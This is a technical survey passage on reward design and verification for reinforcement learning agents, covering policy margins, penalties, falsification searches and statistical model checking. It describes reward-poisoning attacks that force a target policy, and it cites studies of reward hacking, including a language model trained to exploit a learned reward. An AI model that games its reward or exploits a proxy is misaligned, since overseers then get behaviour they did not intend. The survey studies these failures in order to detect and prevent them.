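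Halving κ takes four times as many runs. Features whose totals have a smaller range need fewer runs. For example, arriving at the goal can occur only once in a run, so its total is at most 1 instead of 20, and the same accuracy takes 1/400 as many runs.

The shortfall ξ needs a proven bound. If ξ comes from Bellman inequalities that fail by up to ζ, it can be as large as ζ/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.95 and an allowance of 0.1, ζ can be at most 0.005. The scenario theorem does not bound ξ, because it limits how many constraints fail but not by how much.

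Learning agents rarely come with a bound on α, but the designer can compute one after training. She solves the approximate linear program for the finished reward to get an upper bound on V_max, then subtracts the policy's value as estimated in simulation. If the upper bound is 12.5 and the policy's value is 12.1 ± 0.1, then α is at most 0.5. This is below a margin of m = 0.7, so a deterministic policy passes, however the agent found it.

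### Forcing one policy

Some of the sharpest results about margins come from computer security. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who tampers with the rewards in a training environment so that the agent adopts the attacker's target policy. The attacker wants this policy's average reward per step to exceed that of every other deterministic policy by at least ε, while changing the rewards as little as possible. The setting has no discounting, and every policy keeps returning to every state.

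Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the target policy outperforms all |A|^|S| − 1 other policies by at least ε if and only if it outperforms the |S|(|A| − 1) policies that differ from it in exactly one state by at least ε. For 100 states and four actions, 300 comparisons are enough. The attacker's problem is then a convex program with linear constraints, and it always has a solution.

One can see why by leaving the rewards for the target's own actions alone, so that its average doesn't change. Consider the neighbour that takes action a in state s, and let μ′(s) be the share of its time that it spends there. Lowering R(s, a) by x lowers this neighbour's average by μ′(s)x and affects no other neighbour. It is therefore enough to lower R(s, a) by

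x = max{0, [neighbour's average − target's average + ε] / μ′(s)}.

For example, if the neighbour earns 0.2 more per step than the target but must earn 0.1 less, the reward in s must fall by 3 if the neighbour spends a tenth of its time there, or by 300 if it spends a thousandth.

These reductions give an upper bound on the minimum attack cost. The paper's lower bound is the largest of these reductions multiplied by half the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. If two state-action pairs lead deterministically to different states, the smallest overlap is zero, so the lower bound is also zero and therefore uninformative.

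### Requiring every near-optimal policy to be allowed

A designer is usually less particular than this attacker, since many policies would suit her. Banihashem and colleagues turn the rule for deterministic policies into a design requirement that every deterministic policy within ε of the best take only allowed actions in the states it visits. They multiply values by 1 − γ, so their margin of 0.1 is a difference in unscaled value of 1 for γ = 0.9 and of 10 for γ = 0.99.

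The designer chooses a new reward to minimise its Euclidean distance from her existing reward, minus λ times the score the agent's policy earns under the existing reward. If several policies are near-optimal, she assumes the agent picks the one that is worst for her.

Their hardness theorem holds even in the simplest case, λ = 0, for any fixed positive ε and any fixed γ between 0 and 1. The proof encodes the problem of choosing three-element sets that together contain each element of a larger set exactly once. A designer who doesn't mind the cost can still force one allowed policy by giving a reward of 0 for following it and −1 for departing from it in the states it visits, then multiplying these rewards until the margin is large enough. If the reward scale is fixed, she can't do this, and the environment limits the margin she can achieve.

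To make the problem easier to analyse, Banihashem and colleagues replace it with a surrogate. The designer picks one allowed policy and requires every near-optimal policy to copy it wherever it goes. Any solution also meets the original requirement, and its objective exceeds the true minimum by at most

(ε/μ_min) √(|S||A|),

where μ_min is the smallest positive share of discounted visits that any deterministic policy gives to any state. With 400 state-action pairs, ε = 0.1 and μ_min = 0.001, this is 2,000, far too loose to be informative. The surrogate is also NP-hard, because the designer still has to choose among exponentially many policies. Once she has chosen, a quadratic program finds a reward that forces the policy at close to the lowest cost. The proof extends the neighbour rule to discounted problems in which some states are never visited.

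If actions don't affect transitions, the surrogate has an exact solution. State s then gets the same share of visits, μ(s), under every policy, so the designer can treat each state separately. In each state, she favours the allowed action with the highest original reward. She caps the rewards of all other actions at x and sets the favoured action's reward to x + ε/μ(s). She chooses x so that the total cut from the other actions' rewards equals the amount added to the favoured action's reward.

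Suppose a path has a reward of 1, a forbidden lawn 3 and a puddle 0. If the required gap ε/μ(s) is 1, then x is 1.5, so the path's reward rises to 2.5, the lawn's falls to 1.5 and the puddle's stays at 0. If the state instead receives only 0.001 of the visits and ε is 0.1, the required gap is 100, and the rewards become 68 for the path and −32 for both the lawn and the puddle.

On a scale from −1 to 1 no gap can exceed 2. In such an environment, a mistake in a state with 0.001 of the visits therefore can't cost more than 0.002 of score, or 0.2 of value for γ = 0.99. One rarely visited state can determine the margin for the whole task. (If actions do affect transitions, a wrong move can also cost the agent later rewards, so the limit is less strict.)

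A designer has two ways to avoid this. Banihashem and colleagues suggest that in practice she could apply the rule only in states whose share of visits is above some threshold. She could also use the margin that grows with the number of departures from a reference policy π₀. A gap of ε in each state is then enough, however rare the state. If the program's constraints hold to within η and the agent has a loss of α, its discounted number of departures is at most (η + α)/ε. With η = 0.02, α = 0.38 and ε = 1, this bound is 0.4. With this margin, however, a policy can depart from π₀ in a rare state and still be very nearly optimal.

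For general environments, Banihashem and colleagues offer a local search. It starts with the allowed policy that scores best under the original reward and computes the cost of forcing it. It then forbids one action that this policy takes, finds the best remaining policy, and keeps the change if the objective improves. They tested it on three small navigation problems with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1:

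| Environment | Forcing the best allowed policy | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff edge | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Actions open to hacking | 14.96 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 7.92 |

Lower numbers are better. In the second problem, the search chose a goal worth 5 over one worth 10 because steering the agent to the lesser goal required a much smaller change to the reward. The search can't do worse than its starting point, and Banihashem and colleagues bound how far that starting point can be from the optimum. The bound grows as μ_min shrinks, so it is loose when some policy rarely visits a state. The search also needs a table of states.

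### Ties, misread rewards and random choices

If the margin is zero, a good policy may tie with a bad one, and the result then depends on how the agent breaks ties. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for a network defender who plants decoys to mislead an attacker. The defender can add reward at certain states, up to a fixed budget, and wants the attacker to end up there.

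In one example, an attacker can reach a target worth 3, or pass a decoy on the way to a target worth 2. A defender with a budget of exactly 1 can at best make the two routes tie. She then gets everything she wants if the attacker takes the decoy route and nothing if he doesn't. With any budget above 1, she can put slightly more than 1 on the decoy, which makes that route worth more to him than the other.

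Wu and colleagues look for rewards under which the same policy stays optimal after any small change to the added rewards. They call such a reward an interior point, and use "margin" for the largest total change c that it tolerates. This margin is a distance between reward functions, whereas m is a difference in value. If the attacker misperceives the added rewards by a total of less than c, the defender's payoff stays the same. An interior point exists exactly when the defender can reach her best payoff without spending the whole budget. This result depends on her being paid only at states where she may add reward, and the corresponding condition for other goals is still an open question.

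A designer who knows m can also allow for misread rewards. An error of at most e in every state and action changes the gap between two policies by at most 2e/(1 − γ). With m = 0.7 and γ = 0.95, an agent that is exactly optimal for the misread reward still behaves acceptably if e is below 0.0175. If the agent is also suboptimal for that reward, its suboptimality plus 2e/(1 − γ) must be below 0.7.

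For agents that choose partly at random, Wu and colleagues use a standard model in which the agent maximises its value plus τ times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how random the choices are; with discounting, its total lies between 0 and ln|A|/(1 − γ). The agent accepts a loss of value only if the gain in entropy makes up for it, so

α ≤ τ ln|A| / (1 − γ).

(The published bound is twice as large, because its proof doesn't use the fact that this entropy is never negative.) With four actions, γ = 0.95 and τ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.28. For m = 0.7, the weight on unacceptable policies is then at most 40 per cent. Lowering this bound to one per cent requires a τ of about 0.00025. Multiplying the rewards by 40 would have the same effect, because the entropy bonus doesn't grow with the reward.

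Wu and colleagues find the reward with the largest c by solving a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The integer variables are necessary because the attacker's policy is unknown too. For each state and action, either the attacker never takes that action there or its Bellman inequality holds with equality, and a 0–1 variable records which. A designer who has already chosen the policy she wants doesn't need these variables and can use an ordinary linear program.

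In the experiments, a reward without a margin can lose much of its payoff when the attacker is only slightly suboptimal. On a 6 by 6 grid, the standard and robust methods both predict a payoff of 0.433 for the defender. Against the least favourable attacker within 0.001 of optimal, the standard reward yields 0.107 and the robust one 0.379. On a graph of possible attacks on a network, both methods predict 0.655. Against attackers that are almost exactly optimal, the standard reward yields 0.248 in the worst case and the robust one still yields 0.655. A margin does not protect against a very random agent, though. With τ = 0.1, the payoff on the 6 by 6 grid drops to about 0.001 under either reward.

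The robust program took 10 to 20 rounds, each lasting between 0.2 and 354 seconds on the small grid. The largest grid had 100 cells. The experiments are good evidence that a margin is useful, but much weaker evidence that this way of computing one would work for a robot with 10¹⁰ states.

### How large a penalty makes an optimal policy safe?

Designers often try to create a margin by hand, by subtracting a large penalty when the agent fails. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, when moves are deterministic and failure can't be undone, any penalty above some finite threshold makes every optimal policy safe wherever safety is possible, and also optimal among the safe policies. That threshold is often impossible to compute.

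For a finite environment, a short argument gives a penalty that is always large enough. Call a state doomed if failure is unavoidable from there, and suppose that failure follows within k steps of leaving the last state that isn't doomed. With other rewards between −1 and 1, an agent that stays safe from that last state onwards earns at least −1/(1 − γ). An agent that leaves earns at most 1/(1 − γ), minus a penalty discounted by at most k steps. Staying safe is therefore better if

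p > 2 / [(1 − γ)γᵏ].

For γ = 0.95, this is about 67 when k = 10 and about 6,800 when k = 100. Because it grows so quickly with the time between the fatal move and the failure, a much smaller penalty would be enough if the designer could identify the doomed states and penalise them directly.

Massiani and colleagues assume that the agent optimises exactly. An agent that doesn't may fail late, when discounting has made the penalty small. If it makes the fatal move at time t, its policy falls short of the optimum by at least

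γᵗ [γᵏp − 2/(1 − γ)].

A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment loops forever once it revisits a state, so with 100 states that aren't doomed, it makes the fatal move by t = 99 or not at all. For γ = 0.95 and k = 10, guaranteeing a margin of 0.7 raises the required penalty from 67 to about 254.

That margin is measured on the scale of the other rewards. If the designer divides everything by 255 so that the penalty also fits between −1 and 1, the margin falls below 0.003. Raising the penalty further hardly helps, because the guaranteed margin after such rescaling never exceeds 0.95¹⁰⁹, or about 0.0037. It also makes the rewards for the rest of the task smaller relative to the penalty. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

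Random moves make the required penalty even larger. If at least one policy never fails, a finite penalty is enough, but it must exceed 2/(1 − γ) divided by the smallest positive discounted risk of failure among the deterministic policies. For γ = 0.95 and a smallest risk of one in a million, the penalty must exceed 40 million. If every policy has some chance of failing, no penalty can eliminate the risk, but a penalty can make the agent prefer policies with a lower discounted risk.

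## How can simulation find the failures of a synthesised reward?

A designer who can't prove that her reward satisfies every constraint can instead search in simulation for behaviour that violates one. This search is called falsification. A single counterexample is enough to reject the reward, and it gives her a constraint to add before she solves for the reward again.

### Testing the reward or testing the agent

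A reward designer can look for a *ranking error*, a pair of trajectories that the reward puts in the wrong order. This requires only the returns of the two trajectories and no trained agent. *HERALD* (2026) applies the idea to rewards for language models that search for evidence and cite it. Before any training, it runs paired tests to check whether a rule-breaking answer earns more reward than a legitimate one.

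She can also look for a *disturbance*, such as a slip or a gust of wind, that makes one trained policy fail. *PROBE* (2026) similarly trains an auditing model to provoke distinct rule violations in a fixed target agent. Such a failure doesn't prove the reward is bad, because training may have stopped before finding a safe policy that scores higher. If the policy passes, the reward may still be bad, because some other policy may score just as well and behave worse.

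Finally, she can look for a *near-optimal violator*, an unacceptable policy whose return is close to the best. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives an example with two hand-coded policies. One hides the dirt it stands on and the other carries dirt to the bin. Over 20 random layouts, the hiding policy scored 24.0 under the proxy reward and 0.0 under the true one, while the carrying policy scored 23.9 and 3.6.

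Ranking errors and near-optimal policies that violate the constraints are evidence against the reward itself. A disturbance that makes a policy fail only suggests that the reward may be wrong, so the designer should compare the failing policy's return with that of an acceptable policy. If the failing policy has the higher return, the reward is at fault.

### Auditing rankings

Comparing the returns of a few well-chosen trajectories can reveal a bad reward function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the returns of a drive that crashes halfway and of staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

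They then asked how safe a car must be before driving scores better than parking. Suppose that a successful drive of 10 km scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and crashing halfway scores −50. Driving beats parking if the proportion p of successful drives satisfies 10p − 50(1 − p) > 0, or p > 5/6. That threshold is five successes per crash, or one collision every 55 km. To raise it to 500,000 km per collision, a crash would have to score about −500,000. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would beat parking until crashes were 2,000 times as frequent as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where this standard is unfair. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, so the agents may have learned from somewhat different rankings.

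Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. Let P be the number of pairs that the reward and a person rank the same way, and Q the number they rank in opposite ways. Let X₀ count the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ those that only the person ties. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

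The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In the driving example, a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, which is more than parking earns, but most people would rather park. The reward ranks five of the six pairs among the four options correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

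In one study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent when they also saw a plot of the rankings. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study doesn't show that a person could have supplied that ranking.

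In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners designed a reward from scratch by tuning eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, using the preferences one of the researchers had expressed between video clips. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time for the six participants who saw the coefficient and 20 per cent for the five who didn't (p = 0.042). With groups this small, the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points. Tuning was still laborious, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without.

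The coefficient has the same weakness as a violation probability, because it averages over a chosen set of pairs. Twelve trajectories form 66 pairs, and a reward that reverses only one pair scores 0.97, even if an agent would find and exploit that error. Muslimani and colleagues report that scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200 in their grid world, but they warn that trajectories from one region can hide errors elsewhere. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a proxy reward for written explanations that preferred the worse of two texts 20.8 per cent of the time, because it ignored padding. If there were no ties, that rate corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.58. During training, the proxy reward reached a nearly perfect score while the true reward fell away from it.

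It is therefore better to choose pairs of trajectories that are likely to expose an error. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory with undesirable behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

### Turning a broken rule into a number

To search for failures automatically, an optimiser needs a measure of how close each run came to breaking the rule. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual solution, which starts by writing the rule as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The formula has a *robustness* for each run, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run breaks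 it.

The robustness of "x is at least k" is x − k. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

For the hundred-cell grid, let hₜ be the number of moves from the agent's cell to the nearest hazard at time t, and gₜ the number to the far corner. The rule is that hₜ must always be at least ½ and gₜ must be at most ½ at some time within 99 moves. Its robustness is

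min{ minₜ (hₜ − ½), maxₜ (½ − gₜ) }.

A run that enters a hazard and then reaches the corner scores −0.5. A run that avoids the hazards but gets no closer than three cells from the corner scores −2.5. The time limit matters because no finite run can refute "eventually" without one. Here a limit of 99 moves is enough because no successful route on the grid is longer.

Minimising robustness can lead the search to the wrong failure. An agent that never leaves the start scores −17.5, while entering a hazard scores only −0.5, so the search favours the first failure over the second. Corso and colleagues describe two remedies: rescaling the variables, or measuring each one separately and letting the algorithm choose which to pursue.

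When moves are random, *adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. A second agent chooses the disturbances. At each step it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. If each slip has probability 0.1, one slip adds about −2.3 to this agent's total reward and two add about −4.6, so it looks for a failure that needs only one. The method is useful for testing a policy before deployment, but on its own it provides little information about the reward being tested.

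### Searching among near-optimal policies

To test the reward, the designer can let the search range over policies. Let V̂ be the return of the best policy found so far, and C(π) a measure of how badly π breaks the rule, such as its expected discounted number of violations. The problem is to

maximise C(π) subject to V(π) ≥ V̂ − α.

If the solution is an unacceptable deterministic policy, the margin m is at most α plus the amount by which V̂ falls short of the true optimum. The search therefore gives an upper bound on the margin, while the proofs in synthesis give a lower bound.

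Researchers who want agents with varied skills solve a similar problem. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) maximises the differences among a set of policies while keeping each policy's value above a given fraction of the best. For synthesised rewards, a fixed difference α from the best return is safer than a fraction because returns can be negative. If the best return is −10, for example, 90 per cent of it is −9, which no policy can reach.

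An ordinary learning algorithm can run the search with the help of a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

1. Train an agent on R and record its return as V̂.
2. Train another agent on the combined reward c(s, a) + λR(s, a), where c marks violations.
3. Estimate the new agent's return under R. If it is below V̂ − α, raise λ; otherwise lower λ.
4. Repeat from step 2. Keep every violating policy that meets the return requirement, and update V̂ if any policy exceeds it.

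*Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (2023) adjusts its multiplier similarly, but applies it to the second reward, so the multiplier rises when the return is high enough.

This method can miss violators even if every training run is perfect. Suppose a safe policy has a return of 10, a reckless one has a return of 0 with ten violations, and a third has a return of 9.2 with 0.5 discounted violations. With α = 1, the designer needs to find the third policy. Its combined score is 0.5 + 9.2λ. This beats the safe policy's 10λ only if λ is below 0.625, and the reckless policy's 10 only if λ is above 1.03, so the third policy never has the highest score. The designer can avoid this by setting C to 1 for any policy that violates the rule and 0 otherwise. The third policy then wins for every λ between 0 and 1.25. In practice, she rewards the agent only for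 its first violation, so the state must record whether one has happened.

She can also swap the objective and the constraint, as *DGPO* (2022) does for diversity, and look for the policy with the highest return among those that break the rule. If she has no formal rule, she needs another way to recognise violations. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one language model to exploit a learned reward and a second network to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. Such a detector can be wrong, so a person should check what it flags.

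### The cross-entropy method on the grid

An agent starts in row 1, column 1 of a grid and must reach the opposite corner, in row 10, column 10. Hazards fill row 4 except for a gap in column 9, and row 7 except for a gap in column 6. The shortest safe route goes through both gaps and takes 24 moves, while every 18-move route enters at least one hazard. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.173 for entering a hazard, with γ = 0.95. If training produced a policy that follows the safe route, with a return of 0.95²³ ≈ 0.307, tests of that policy would find nothing wrong.

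The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over candidates and repeatedly shifts it towards the best ones. To keep the numbers small, we describe a route by the two columns in which it crosses rows 4 and 7. The method then searches for the highest-scoring violator as follows.

1. Draw many pairs of columns, at first uniformly.
2. Simulate the routes and discard the safe ones.
3. Rank the others by return and keep the best, up to a tenth of all draws.
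4. Set the probability of each column to its share among the routes kept, separately for the two rows.
5. Return to step 1 with the new probabilities.

With a very large sample, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Lowest return kept | Chance of drawing the best violator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.262 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.297 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.334 | 18% |

By round 4 every draw is the best violator, which goes through the gap in column 9 and then crosses row 7 in column 10. It enters a hazard on move 15 and arrives on move 18. Its return under this reward is 0.334, which is higher than the safe route's.

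With only 100 candidates, the designer could have tried them all. To search over whole policies, she would give each cell its own probabilities for the four moves and follow the same steps. However, if she draws only 100 pairs in round 1, she misses the best violator with probability 0.37. Column 10 then usually drops out of the distribution, and the search can never find that route. Mixing in some uniform draws in every round keeps column 10 possible.

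The method needs only a final score for each run, but Corso and colleagues note that the space it searches grows exponentially with the length of a run. Tree searches can reuse parts of earlier runs, but many require a simulator that can replay or restore a state. Reinforcement learning handles long runs and random moves, though it may need many simulations.

### Repairing the reward

Each counterexample that falsification finds in simulation becomes a new constraint. The reward is then synthesised again, and a policy is trained on it and tested in the same way. This loop resembles constraint generation, except that it uses a search that can miss violations instead of an exact planner.

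The penalty of 0.173 came from such a loop. The designer fixes the reward for arriving at 1 and looks for the smallest penalty x under which the shortest safe route beats every known violator by 0.01. In round 1 she knows of none, so x = 0, and the search finds an 18-move route that enters a hazard on move 8. The new constraint is

0.307 ≥ 0.418 − 0.698x + 0.01,

which gives x = 0.173. In round 2 the search finds the route described above, and the constraint 0.307 ≥ 0.418 − 0.488x + 0.01 raises x to 0.248. The second violator requires a larger penalty because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes later. No route through a hazard now comes within 0.01 of the safe route, so the loop stops.

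If the designer keeps every constraint and computes feature expectations exactly, the loop can't return to an earlier reward. Suppose also that each counterexample breaks its constraint by at least τ, and that no entry of a difference vector exceeds G in absolute value. Any later weights must then differ from the current ones by at least τ/G in L1 distance. Under an L1 bound on the weights, at most (1 + 2G/τ)ᵈ such vectors can fit, so the loop must end. For two features, G = 20 and τ = 0.01, the bound is about 16 million rounds, which is too loose to be a useful estimate.

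The loop can keep returning to the same failures if the designer discards old constraints. In the rover example, the features can't separate firm sand from soft sand. If she replaces the firm-sand constraint with the soft-sand one, the rover avoids firm sand too, and correcting that failure restores the original weights. If she keeps both constraints, the program fails to find weights that satisfy them, and she needs a new feature rather than another round of training. Noisy estimates of feature expectations can also make a corrected failure reappear.

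*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes a similar loop that repairs the policy rather than the reward. If an exact verifier supplies the counterexamples, the final policy is safe, but the loop doesn't always terminate.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a neural network's correction to a hand-written reward. In each round they train a policy on the corrected reward, collect preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, and refit the correction to all the preferences so far. They prove that if the optimal policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences of a particular kind, a corrected reward that agrees with all of them, and comparisons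 that cover every trajectory the two policies can produce. It doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing.

They tested the loop on pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic control and a small grid world, with simulated preferences and three random seeds. It matched or beat every rival method within the preference budget, while some rivals' performance oscillated or declined as they received more preferences. In the insulin task, however, the policy eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward continued for longer than it had in the loop. The search had therefore missed failures that longer training could expose.

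Manual tuning carries the same risk. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the agent behaved well. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training length used to tune it. After the loop stops, the designer should therefore search again with a different algorithm and a larger budget.

### Counterexamples and failed searches

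Before adding a counterexample, the designer should check that it really breaks the rule and recompute its return, using fresh runs if moves are random. A confirmed counterexample refutes the reward in that simulator, however she found it, but the shortcut may not exist in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that, on sufficiently large sets of policies, any non-trivial proxy reward that isn't equivalent to the true one can be hacked. It proves an analogous result for inaccurate models of the environment. If a counterexample depends on a flaw in the simulator, the designer should repair the simulator rather than add the counterexample, because the extra constraint could rule out a good reward.

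A search that finds no failure doesn't prove there are none, as the lost column in the grid shows. The designer also needs a *coverage argument*, a reason why the tests she ran support conclusions about the ones she didn't run. Trying all 100 pairs of columns covers every route of that form but no other policies. An exact planner covers all policies. Independent random runs can bound a failure probability, but only for the policy and distribution she sampled.

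For disturbances, Corso and colleagues describe a measure called dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in the space of possible runs that contains no test. If the dispersion is at most r, robustness changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every tested run has a robustness above Lr, then no untested run can fail. Like the continuity argument for Bellman inequalities, this guarantee is practical only in a few dimensions. If an 18-step run has one disturbance between 0 and 1 at each step, bringing every possible run within 0.05 of a test in each coordinate takes 10¹⁸ tests, compared with 1,000 for a run with three disturbances.

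## What can statistical model checking certify about a synthesised reward?

If a search in simulation finds no failure, the designer still doesn't know how often failures occur. She can use *statistical model checking* to estimate or test the probability that a run of the trained policy satisfies a formal property. She runs the policy many times and checks each run against the property. The result has a stated confidence, but it applies only to that policy, and agents trained on the same reward function can learn many different policies.

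### Clean runs as coin flips

Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens in an MDP. Suppose each run starts afresh with new random numbers, and the property has a time limit, so every run either passes or fails. Each run then fails independently with the same unknown probability f. In a hundred-cell grid with slippery moves, for example, the property might be that the agent reaches the far corner within 200 moves and never enters a hazard.

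The simplest test fixes the number of runs n in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed failure rate is within κ of f, with probability at least 1 − b, if

n ≥ ln(2/b) / (2κ²).

For an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 95 per cent, the formula gives 18,445 runs. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) uses the same formula to plan its simulations. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states, so a robot with 10¹⁰ states needs no more runs than the grid. But an error of 0.01 is too large if the designer cares about failures that happen once in a thousand runs, and reducing it to 0.0005 requires 7.4 million runs.

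If she only wants to show that failures are rare, she can require every run to be clean, as in the test of a finished reward on fresh constraints. If 2,995 runs are all clean, she can claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a policy that failed at that rate would pass with probability 0.999 to the power 2,995, which is just under 5 per cent. The test is so strict that a policy that fails once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26 per cent chance of being rejected.

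A test that tolerates one failure needs 4,742 runs. The designer has to choose between the two tests before she starts. If she plans for 2,995 runs, sees one failure and carries on to 4,742, a policy with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets her look at the results after every run. Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, apply it to formal properties of simulated systems. In terms of failure rates, the designer picks a rate f₀ that she would be happy with and a higher rate f₁ that she wants to reject. Between them lies an indifference region, where she will accept either verdict. After each run she updates the ratio

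(probability of the results so far if f = f₁) / (probability of the results so far if f = f₀).

She accepts the policy when the ratio falls to b/(1 − b), rejects it when the ratio reaches (1 − b)/b, and otherwise simulates another run. (Younes and Simmons print the two stopping rules the wrong way round. They also allow a different error probability for each verdict.)

The error guarantee follows from the definition of the ratio. Every sequence of results that leads to acceptance is at most b/(1 − b) times as likely under f₁ as under f₀. The probabilities of these sequences under f₁ therefore add up to at most b/(1 − b), so a policy with failure rate f₁ has at most that chance of being accepted, which is 5.3 per cent for b = 0.05. The same argument with f₀ and f₁ swapped limits the chance of rejecting a policy with failure rate f₀.

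With f₀ = 0.0005, f₁ = 0.0015 and b = 0.05, each failure multiplies the ratio by 3 and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.999. The designer accepts the policy after 2,942 clean runs if there are no failures, and each failure raises the number of clean runs needed by about 1,100. Three failures in the first 350 runs lead to rejection, so a policy that fails 5 per cent of the time is rejected after about 60 runs on average.

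A fixed-size test with the same two error limits needs about 10,500 runs for any policy. The sequential test averages about 6,000 at f₀ and fewer than 5,000 at f₁. It is slowest inside the indifference region, where the average reaches about 9,000 because the effects of failures and clean runs on the ratio nearly cancel. Younes and Simmons note that the number of runs has no definite upper limit, though a truncated test can impose one.

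Some tasks have several requirements, such as limits on hazards and on late arrivals. To accept a policy on k requirements, Younes and Simmons divide the allowed chance of wrong acceptance by k. Rejection needs no such division, since failing one requirement is enough. PRISM, a tool for checking probabilistic models, offers both confidence intervals and the sequential test.

### Failures too rare to simulate directly

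Suppose a robot enters a hazard only if it slips on three particular moves, each with probability 0.01. The failure rate is then one in a million. Estimating this rate to within 10 per cent of its value, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 384 million ordinary runs.

*Importance sampling* makes rare events more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. If the designer raises the probability of a slip to 0.5 on those three moves, one run in eight fails. Each failing run is then weighted by the ratio of its true probability to its altered one, so it counts as (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 of a failure. This weight exactly offsets the higher frequency of failures, so the average over all runs is still an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. About 2,700 runs now give the same accuracy.

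The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if she overlooks a second cause of failure. Suppose a sensor fault also sends the robot into the hazard, and occurs with probability one in 10,000 per run. With probability 0.76, none of the 2,700 runs contains a sensor fault, and she then reports a failure rate near one in a million when the true rate is a hundred times higher. She can't detect the error from the results, because the estimate looks precise.

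*Splitting* keeps the original probabilities and divides the path to failure into stages. The designer runs simulations to estimate the chance of a first slip and saves the states where one occurs. She starts many new runs from those states to estimate the chance of a second slip, then does the same for the third. Multiplying the three estimates gives an estimate of the failure rate. With about 114,000 runs per stage, or 342,000 in all, she reaches the same accuracy as before. She needs a simulator that can save and restore its state, and a measure of progress towards failure. This method can also miss causes of failure that don't pass through her stages.

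### One policy in one simulator

Even a perfect test result can't show that the reward is correct. In the 10 by 10 grid, the policy that followed the safe route would pass every test described so far, although its reward ranked a shortcut through a hazard above that route.

The result also depends on the simulator. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), which is about moving learned robot policies from simulation to hardware, warns that the conclusions of such tests depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions cover the real ones. If the simulator's probability for any set of next states is off by at most x at each step, its failure probability over H steps is off by at most Hx. With H = 200 and x = 0.00001, the error can be as large as 0.2 percentage points, twice the failure rate that 2,995 failure-free runs were meant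 to exclude.

Statistical model checking also works with neural networks, since the designer only has to run them. In deep statistical model checking, the network picks the action whenever the model of the task leaves a choice. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021) describes a trial on a driving task in which the car had to reach its goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), researchers have since used the method to improve trained policies as well as to test them, but the method needs an executable formal model of the task.

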